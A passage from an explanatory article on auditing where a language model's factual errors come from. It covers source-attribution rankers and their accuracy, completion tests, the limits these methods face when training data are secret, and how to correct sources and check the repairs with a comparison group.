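| Question inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Question surrounded by filler | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect question | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Even in the easiest case, the trained ranker left the true source out of its top ten for almost a quarter of the answers. For indirect questions, it left the source out more than four-fifths of the time. A third method, which combined text search with a comparison of the model's internal activity, averaged 42.3%, and text search provided nearly all of the benefit of the combination.

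Real audits would be harder because the ranker learned from thousands of answers whose source the researchers knew, and an auditor rarely has such examples. The collection also always contained the right article. If that article is missing, a ranker will still return ten documents, and one of them may look like the source.

Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, but does not prove that the document caused it. This difference matters because training a model on a dataset full of known errors may not make it favour them, as in Gracia's null result on legal data.

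The most direct way to prove that a document caused an error is to train the model with and without it and compare the answers. This is practical for a small finetuning set but not for a large pretraining run. It can also mislead when other documents repeat the same error. If ten explainers give the same wrong figure, removing any one of them will probably change nothing, so each will look harmless even though together they caused the error. The checker should remove all ten at once.

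### When the training data are secret

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, which limits each method differently.

| Method | What it can still show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a public corpus | The error was online, in a collection that many developers use | That this developer kept the page after filtering |
| Completion test | The model has probably met the passage or a copy of it | Which copy, or which dataset |
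| Attribution | Which of the documents the checker already has best supports the answer | Whether the developer trained on any of them |
| Search on and off | Whether the error depends on retrieved pages | Whether an error without search was learned or invented |

Training is by far the most likely explanation for a strange error if the error appears in a public archive before the model's training cutoff, the model completes the original passage with it, and a model trained on earlier data does not. Even then, the checker should write "probably learned from a copy of this page" rather than "learned from this page".

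An ordinary error can rarely be traced to a single source. If a model answers "about 12%", the number could have come from the university group's paper, any explainer or an unrelated study, and no completion test can determine which.

### After the source turns up

The checker first asks the publisher for a correction, sending the faulty sentence and the matching passage from the primary source. A corrected page improves search-based answers as soon as systems fetch the new version, and it improves future training data. It doesn't fix copies on other sites or models that have already learned the error.

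Builders can correct an error in their own corpus or reference collection and record what they changed. If people need a document in its original form, builders can label it instead, though the evidence that labels work is stronger for retrieval than for training. It makes sense to remove a document with nothing sound in it, but builders should first look for copies, rewritten versions and question-and-answer pairs that a program made from it, because any that remain will keep the error in the data.

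After any of these repairs, the auditor should ask the same questions again, including the controls, which will show whether the repair damaged other knowledge. If the builder finetuned the model on corrections, the auditor should also ask newly worded questions, since the model may have learned only the answers to the old ones.

A comparison group helps because some answers will improve for reasons other than the corrections, such as an unannounced model update or luck. In the invented audit, 14 claims came out wrong with search on. The auditor could correct the pages behind seven of them, chosen at random, in a test copy of the system and leave the other seven alone for a few days. If six of the corrected seven then come out right and only one of the others does, the corrections probably worked. If five of the untouched seven have improved as well, something else in the system has changed.
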